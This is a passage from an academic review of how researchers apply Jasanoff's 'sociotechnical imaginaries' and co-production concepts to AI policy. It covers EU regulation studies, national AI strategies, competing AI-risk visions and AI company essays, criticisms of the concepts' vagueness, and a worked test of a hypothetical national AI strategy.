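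In the study, many academics, NGO staff and journalists in Germany and the United States described AI as a tool and rejected both utopian and catastrophic visions. One American compared AI to a hammer, which does nothing by itself. That view puts responsibility on the people who use AI, but it leaves little room for the worry, central to much AI safety research, that a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend.

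Public consultations give researchers more material to study. Onur Bakiner (2023) analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act. According to the summary in *The Stories We Govern By*, the respondents held conflicting imaginaries about what AI is and how it relates to society, how far law can or should steer technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene in scientific and technical debates. Different groups framed their concerns differently, and many disagreed with the lawmakers about what AI's characteristics imply for regulation. Consultation responses record opposition that is not visible in the finished law. But organisations respond to consultations to influence the law, so a response may reflect a bargaining position rather than a sincere vision of the future.

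Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, also studied official texts, but focused on the role these give companies. They compared the EU's ethics guidelines of 2019, the AI Act of 2024 and the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI of 2025, using an eight-part coding scheme that included the desired future, the risks and the actors responsible. They conclude that the EU now treats large technology companies as co-producers of the rules as well as objects of regulation, especially in managing systemic risks from the most capable models. This matters for safety because it affects who decides what counts as an adequate safeguard. The documents can show that companies received this role, but the further claim that the EU took its way of thinking from Silicon Valley needs evidence of how it adopted those ideas. They point to other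 research on the technology sector's heavy lobbying in Brussels, which makes the claim plausible.

Few researchers have watched governments write an AI strategy, but Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) observed three drafting committees over six months for *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*. They also read 22 European strategies and held three interviews. They found that strategies attach social values to AI, tie it to national culture and everyday life, and then contrast fear with hope to make action seem urgent. The observations suggest that drafters did this deliberately, and wrote for the public as well as for officials. The 2021 article had no such evidence of intention. Bucher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace effects on behaviour or measure what readers feel. They describe the strategies as sociotechnical imaginaries,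 but their analysis depends on theories of narrative and emotion and would change little without Jasanoff's concept.

In *AI Imaginaries in Asia*, Schneider and Yu (2025) introduce ten studies of how people in the region picture AI, and argue against treating Silicon Valley's vision as universal. They quote Jasanoff's definition but draw at greater length on the philosophers Cornelius Castoriadis and Yuk Hui.

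### Visions of AI risk

*The Stories We Govern By* deals with AI safety most directly. It compares three texts, each representing a wider camp: *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction; the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen; and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's harms to marginalised communities. The comparison covers the future each camp wants or fears, its view of the social order, the role it gives science and technology, and how much influence it leaves people.

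MIRI argues that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals would disempower or kill humanity, and calls for an international "off switch" to halt development. Andreessen expects growth and free markets to solve every material problem and treats regulation as an enemy. DAIR wants communities to shape technology or refuse it. The study's main finding is that all three positions are deterministic, since each expects a fixed outcome unless society adopts the remedy it proposes. The study recommends a pragmatic approach that judges policies by their observable results. It is fairly positive about the UK's AI Security Institute, which works on both catastrophic risks and present harms.

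The charge of determinism is too broad. "Unless we act, this will happen" is a conditional forecast, and people make such forecasts because they believe action can change the outcome. The same charge would apply to a warning about an unsafe bridge. The study is more convincing when it notes that MIRI's remedy gives most of the power to governments and international bodies and little to ordinary citizens. But one text can't represent everyone who works on AI safety, many of whom do technical research and don't call for a halt. The study also calls the dangerous scenarios speculative, but comparing rhetoric can't settle how likely they are.

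It is also doubtful that these texts express imaginaries in Jasanoff's sense. Her definition refers to desirable futures, but MIRI describes one that it wants to prevent. Extending the term to feared futures has some basis in her work, since her 2015 chapter also mentions futures "to be shunned and avoided". Evidence that institutions have adopted the three visions is harder to find. The study notes similar assumptions in several countries' policies but leaves open how the ideas reached policymakers.

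### From states to companies

By 2024 Katzenbach and Richter were on a conference panel with Stanusch, Rogers and colleagues, *AI Industry Expectations and Underperforming Imaginaries*, about how the industry shapes expectations of the future and what alternatives exist. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) takes this change of subject furthest. It studies two essays from autumn 2024 about the benefits of advanced AI, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Altman's essay is about 1,000 words long, and Amodei's is about ten times as long.

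Companies have no electorate and cannot make law, so Barkett has to justify applying to them a concept designed for states. He argues that a vision's effect is what matters. A chief executive's essay, like a government's science policy, can publicly settle which futures seem possible and who should be in charge of them, though voters can remove only the government.

Barkett reads both essays closely and finds the same four moves in each. Each writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei, for example, criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, then predicts cures for most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. Both writers also present AI as the natural next stage of history, as when Altman reduces decades of disputed research and investment to "deep learning worked". They admit risks, but in Barkett's view this adds to their credibility without changing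 their forecasts. Finally, they describe a future that nobody could reach without companies like theirs, while hardly mentioning commercial interests.

Since OpenAI and Anthropic compete and differ in their attitudes to risk, Barkett concludes that the shared pattern comes at least partly from their position. If so, even a company's sincere warnings about safety can strengthen its claim to be in charge. He therefore doubts that asking companies to be humbler will help, because their leaders already profess humility. Citing Jasanoff's technologies of humility, he proposes forums in which companies would have to appear as parties with commercial interests, though he leaves open who would take part and how the forums would work.

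Two essays are a small basis for a claim about the position of AI companies, especially when they are of the same type and appeared within weeks of each other. The first move is also hard to find in Altman's essay, where Barkett's evidence is a brief admission that the story will not be entirely positive. He also counts Amodei's near-silence about Anthropic as a sign that the company is presenting itself as indispensable. Frequent praise would presumably have counted too, so it is hard to see what evidence could have contradicted his reading.

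Barkett describes the essays as vanguard visions and as attempts to establish an imaginary. He says that only evidence of how audiences received them could show that those attempts succeeded.

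## Criticisms that the concepts are vague or hard to apply, and the replies

Several scholars have criticised sociotechnical imaginaries, the concept that AI researchers seem to borrow most often, and some of their objections also apply to co-production. Some of the replies are indirect and come from general guidance by Jasanoff's Harvard programme or from papers that predate the criticism they help to answer.

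### When does a vision become an imaginary?

In a 2020 editorial for the journal *Social Studies of Science*, Sergio Sismondo wrote that a vision has to be stable enough to affect people's choices, because otherwise the analyst may only be reading it into the material. He also observed that imaginaries are usually contested and without clear boundaries, so a researcher has to find something steady enough to guide decisions even while people argue about it. Rudek (2021), in *Capturing the invisible. Sociotechnical imaginaries of energy. The critical overview*, cites the editorial for a different requirement, that the concept itself must be stable, meaning that researchers should agree on what they are studying, how and why.

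Carrigan traces the problem to the 2015 definition, under which a vision can be more or less collectively held, institutionally stabilised and publicly performed. A vision can meet one of these criteria strongly and another weakly, so two visions that both qualify may have little in common. Hendriks and colleagues summarise research on Sweden that illustrates the problem. Technical experts and some policymakers there backed technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the idea never caught on in wider society. Whether Sweden had an imaginary of carbon removal depends on how strictly one reads "collectively held".

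Carrigan suspects that Jasanoff's rule that a vision must be "communally adopted" is circular, because researchers may call a vision communal just because it has spread. People may pick up an idea one by one from friends and colleagues, and he can't see what distinguishes this from adoption by a community. He also thinks the concept hides disagreement inside a group. The British Labour Party, for example, has a left, a centre and a right, and each of these contains smaller groups with their own pictures of the future.

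Bacchi has the same worry about nations. She objects to phrases such as "the American sociotechnical imagination" and compares them with the older term "political culture". That term caught on in the United States in the 1920s, a time of strikes and riots, partly because it made a divided country sound united.

The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society defends some looseness. It argues in its guide that good concepts are elastic, and that "democracy" meant different things in ancient Athens, in 1787 and in 1920. But it also says that concepts have limits and become meaningless when researchers apply them to everything. An individual's vision counts as an imaginary only if other people adopt it and start working to make it real. The program recommends the concept chiefly for studying moments when a new arrangement of science and society is emerging, disputed or becoming stable.

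That rule is clearer than "communally adopted", but it still sets no minimum. Twenty engineers at a start-up who believe their founder and build what he describes would seem to satisfy it. The comparison with democracy does not help much either, because people who disagree about democracy can point to familiar tests, such as whether a government can lose an election.

In a commentary published alongside Bacchi's remarks, the education and policy researchers Kiesewetter, Rahm and Tangnäs suggest another solution, which is to treat "collectively imagined" as "often represented as". A researcher would then claim only that speakers and documents keep describing the future in a certain way. Texts can support that claim, but making it means giving up the idea that a community actually holds the vision, which was much of the concept's appeal.

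### How researchers study imaginaries

Rudek, a sociologist at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, examined how researchers use the concept. He collected 135 abstracts published between 2009 and January 2020 and analysed the 43 articles that dealt with energy. Twenty-one of these used the 2015 definition, while 17 used the earlier one, which ties imaginaries to nations. Rudek also counted ten theories and related concepts that researchers combined with imaginaries, including theories of utopia, of everyday practice and of how governments steer conduct. Some combinations were awkward. Jasanoff places imaginaries in the interpretive tradition, which starts from how people make sense of their world, but in the abstracts the concept appeared more closely linked with the word "system" than with "actor".

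Only seven of the 43 articles gave a clear plan of analysis that identified the parts of each imaginary and how they were connected. Most of the others listed imaginaries without asking where they came from. The articles also drew on a narrow range of material. Twenty-two used documents from governments or other major players in energy. Only two relied on observing everyday life, which is odd because the most popular of the ten theories, social practice theory, is about what people do.

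Rudek concludes that some basic questions remain open. Jasanoff and Kim do not explain how a vision comes to be shared or why one vision prevails over others, and researchers have no agreed way to measure an imaginary's effects.

Rudek's remedy is a model he calls the "sociotechnical imaginaries cycle". It starts with private visions of how technology could improve society. The people who hold them negotiate and form coalitions until institutions adopt a common version, which officials, NGOs and artists then repeat in laws, strategies and popular culture. The shared vision raises narrower expectations about particular projects, and these attract money and staff. Smaller groups still hold rival visions, which may eventually replace the shared one. Rudek cites communities in Thailand and the Philippines that developed renewable energy or resisted a coal plant. He would measure an imaginary's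 influence by comparing practices, policies, funding and research priorities.

The cycle is a useful list of places to look, but it doesn't solve the problem of measurement. If a government funds exactly what its vision promised, the vision may have led to the funding, or an industry lobby may have produced both. A researcher could tell which only by finding cases where the vision and the lobby's interests diverged. Rudek also wants to study imaginaries alongside two more of Jasanoff's concepts, bioconstitutionalism and "civic epistemologies", meaning a society's settled ways of judging claims to knowledge. Both are about as broad as imaginaries, so adding them would probably make the work harder.

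Jasanoff's programme largely agrees with him about which material to study. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Methodological Pointers* warns that official texts "tend to favor the imaginations of elites". Companies often publish no official records of their thinking, so their advertisements, films and websites may reveal more. Researchers can study the many unspoken parts of an imaginary through open-ended interviews and by watching people at work. Public controversies are a good source on people with less power, who leave fewer documents. Comparing countries reveals assumptions that each society takes for granted.

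If most of the 43 energy articles relied on narrower evidence than this, the researchers are partly at fault. The guidance helps less with deciding how much evidence is enough, or what to do when interviews and official texts disagree. According to the guidance, interpretive comparison also does not necessarily aim at causal claims that hold across cases, whereas Rudek wants to know what imaginaries cause.

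### Do the concepts explain anything?

Jasanoff thinks it is often a mistake to ask what imaginaries cause. In *Renewing the Future*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2021) complain that energy researchers treat an imaginary "as if it drops ready-made into history" and then use it to explain why a country did or did not switch to renewable power. They would rather explain the imaginary itself, so they ask how "sustainable" came to mean "renewable", and how "renewable" came to mean solar panels and similar equipment, when people had older ideas of living in a way that renews itself.

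They also warn that imprecise use dilutes a concept. When a reviewer asked them to consider the weaknesses of the approach, they replied in a footnote to their manuscript that the request was puzzling, since interpretive concepts are not strong or weak but either illuminate something or fail to.

Jasanoff and Simmet offer two cases to show what the approach can reveal. For one, Simmet spent eight months doing fieldwork with a development NGO in Senegal that planned to use solar power to chill milk from rural producers for sale in Dakar. The NGO called this sustainable development, but its diagrams showed the villagers mainly as technicians, accountants and managers for the equipment, and its staff expected women to become entrepreneurs and repay small loans. Jasanoff and Simmet conclude that the project continued an older programme of making poor people economically productive, now described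 in the vocabulary of renewable energy. A study that measured only the spread of solar power would have missed this.

The Indian case is weaker because it rests on a day's visit to Pavagada Solar Park in Karnataka. A guard who had given up his family's farmland was content with a guaranteed income for 25 years, while men in a nearby village complained of bad bargains and no work. From these conversations and the landscape, Jasanoff and Simmet argue that the park displaced other ways of living renewably on the land. They may be right, but a few conversations can't show how the villagers understood renewal before the park was built.

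Researchers can reasonably study where a vision came from without treating it as a cause. But "illuminating" is a poor standard for settling disagreements, because two researchers can find opposite readings of the same strategy illuminating. Jasanoff has also not kept to the non-causal view. In a 2013 article that Bacchi quotes, she and Kim call imaginaries "powerful cultural resources that help shape social responses to innovation". If imaginaries help shape responses, it is fair to ask how much and how anyone can tell. The same questions apply to Bareis and Katzenbach's argument that national AI strategies help bring about the futures they describe.

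Carrigan raises a similar doubt about co-production. Jasanoff wants to overcome oppositions such as the one between structure (the social conditions people live under) and agency (their ability to act). Carrigan would keep these apart, because an analyst who merges them can no longer see how they vary or how one affects the other. The Harvard programme accepts that imaginaries span both structure and agency, but considers this an advantage.

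Carrigan presents his objection as a suspicion about imaginaries, but it also applies to the idea that definitions of AI and political order develop together. Frahm and Schiølin showed that EU experts were defining AI and building a political order in the same documents. A sceptic could accept that and still ask whether the experts would have defined AI differently if the EU had not wanted more authority. Saying that the two developed together is a description of what happened, and it does not answer this question.

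Beck, Jasanoff and colleagues (2021), in *The governance of sociotechnical transformations to sustainability*, come closest to a reply. They compare Britain, which returned to nuclear power, with Germany, which turned to renewables. To them, differences in industry or policy networks seem too superficial to explain such a sharp contrast between similar democracies. They suggest that the contrast may owe more to what state and society in each country expect of each other, and that such patterns go beyond ordinary causal analysis.

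But this is an ordinary causal explanation of why the two countries chose differently, so it needs ordinary evidence. The argument is stronger if British and German expectations of the state already differed before the energy policies did. If they diverged only afterwards, the policies may have produced the expectations. Evidence about timing would also answer much of Carrigan's objection, and a co-productionist could collect it without assuming that influence runs in only one direction.

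### Power, infrastructure and dependence

Other critics think the concept leads researchers to study the wrong things. Maxigas and ten Oever (2023) argue in *Overcoming Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, a call for conference papers, that it has reached the limits of what it can explain. They say it neglects unequal power over the design and upkeep of infrastructure, and they want researchers to stop relying mainly on visions, opinions and identities. They propose returning to the concept of ideology, following the French philosopher Louis Althusser, who held that ideology exists in institutions and material practices as well as in language.

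In *5G and the notion of network ideology*, ten Oever (2021) had already made a fuller case than a call for papers, which only states a position. He studied the mobile network standard 5G by reading technical standards and engineers' mailing lists, interviewing engineers, observing the main standards body and running experimental networks. The public vision of 5G was of faster connections, shorter delays, more devices and smart cities. The early internet had a simple network that passed data between capable computers at its edges, so users controlled much of what happened. The 5G standards move more of that control into the network, where operators and their partners hold it, a change that the public vision hardly covered.

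ten Oever does not dismiss imaginaries. He grants that they explain very well how groups with different interests come to cooperate, and how a technology wins political and public support. His claim is that the vision makes the network acceptable while engineers settle in the standards who will control it. AI policy offers an obvious parallel. A government may write at length about technological independence, but a researcher who wants to know who controls its AI systems also has to read the contracts for cloud computing.

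*Neocolonialism and the Technopolitics of Specialization* (Imbong, 2023) builds on work by Daniel McCarthy to argue that researchers tacitly assume every country controls its own technical systems and its own ways of deciding which knowledge counts. Austria fits this assumption. It could form an imaginary of a nuclear-free nation because it was able to keep nuclear power off its soil. But many poorer countries depend on foreign companies for technology, patents and research money. Following the economist Samir Amin, Imbong calls this neocolonialism, meaning domination without direct political rule. Visions that people in such a country seem to share may be "no more than neocolonial imaginaries". He adds that visions imposed from abroad weaken local scientists' ability to take part in co-production.

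*Dreamscapes of Modernity* includes studies of colonial rule, such as the chapter on Cecil Rhodes, but Imbong answers that indirect control after independence works differently. His evidence about the field is limited to the five most cited articles that Google Scholar returned for "sociotechnical imaginaries" in December 2021, two of them by Jasanoff and Kim, and he leaves detailed cases from the global South to future research. His objection still matters for AI, because a country that rents its computing power and models from American or Chinese companies can publish a confident strategy that someone reading the text alone might take for an independent vision. Maxigas and ten Oever (2023), in *Geopolitics in the infrastructural ideology of 5G*, start from a related assumption, that what people imagine reflects their place in the global division of labour.

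Beck and colleagues had addressed some of the same issues before these critics published in 2023. They ask who gets to imagine the future, whose visions count, and who bears the risks. They also say that material systems help stabilize an imaginary, and warn that a vision of change can reinforce lock-in by justifying existing infrastructure. Their table on nuclear power compares risk, policy and controversy in the United States, Germany, India and Britain. It lists energy self-sufficiency among India's aims, but does not cover a country's dependence on foreign suppliers.

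The Senegalese study is a better answer to Imbong. Jasanoff and Simmet describe NGO officers and local officials reshaping their plans to win a grant of one million euros from a European Union programme, and they conclude that villagers and development agencies alike came to depend more on money from the global North. Researchers using the concept can therefore notice dependence, but the 2015 definition doesn't direct them to look for it, because it doesn't mention who pays for a vision or who owns the technology. ten Oever's objection still holds for the same reason. A study of imaginaries can include technical standards, but the definition doesn't require researchers to examine them.

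### Testing one national AI strategy

The dispute over vagueness is easier to handle if a researcher splits the 2015 definition into parts and asks what evidence each part requires. Suppose a government publishes a national AI strategy promising that AI will keep rural clinics open by doing much of the work of scarce doctors. The text alone can supply some of the evidence.

| Part of the definition | What the text can supply | What the researcher must find elsewhere |
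|---|---|---|
| A vision of a desirable future | The promise of clinics that stay open | Little more |
| Attainable through, and supportive of, advances in science and technology | The claim that AI will make this possible, and plans for more AI research | Little more, since the definition does not require that the technology work |
| Shared understandings of social life and order | The drafters' assumptions about what doctors, patients and the state owe one another | Interviews and observation in clinics, to see whether others share these assumptions |
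| Collectively held | At most, a list of organisations that the government consulted | Surveys, consultation responses, local media and opposition parties' programmes |
| Institutionally stabilised | Announced budgets, targets and new agencies | Money actually spent, staff hired, laws passed, and survival after a change of government |
| Publicly performed | One performance, the publication itself | Repeated speeches, demonstrations and working clinics that people can visit |

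The entries on stability and performance partly follow Beck and colleagues, who look for resource allocation, research priorities and set procedures, and for a vision that is continually rehearsed in public. They add that a vision has to suit how a society judges claims to knowledge. A minister's demonstration at a model clinic might persuade people in some countries, while people in others would wait for a clinical trial.

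A researcher has to answer Bacchi's question about which collective does the imagining before collecting evidence, because the evidence needed depends on the answer. If the collective is the health ministry, a few dozen interviews might be enough. If it is the nation, the researcher needs evidence from patients and nurses, including those who dislike the plan. The Harvard guide permits either choice, but a study that sets out to describe the nation's vision and ends up describing the ministry's has changed its claim.

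The results may well be mixed. The government might fund the clinics through two elections while most patients have never heard of the strategy, or the public might eagerly expect AI doctors while the budget lapses after a year. A yes-or-no verdict would hide this, so it is better to report each part separately. In the first case, the report would say that the vision is stable and that officials hold it but the public does not. Reporting this way would turn Carrigan's complaint about degrees into a finding.

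A strategy can also fail this test, which matters because critics call the concept vague. If the money never arrives, other ministries describe AI in different terms, and nobody repeats the promise after the launch, then the strategy contained a vision but not a sociotechnical imaginary. To answer Imbong's objection, a researcher would also have to read the contracts that show who owns the software in the clinics.
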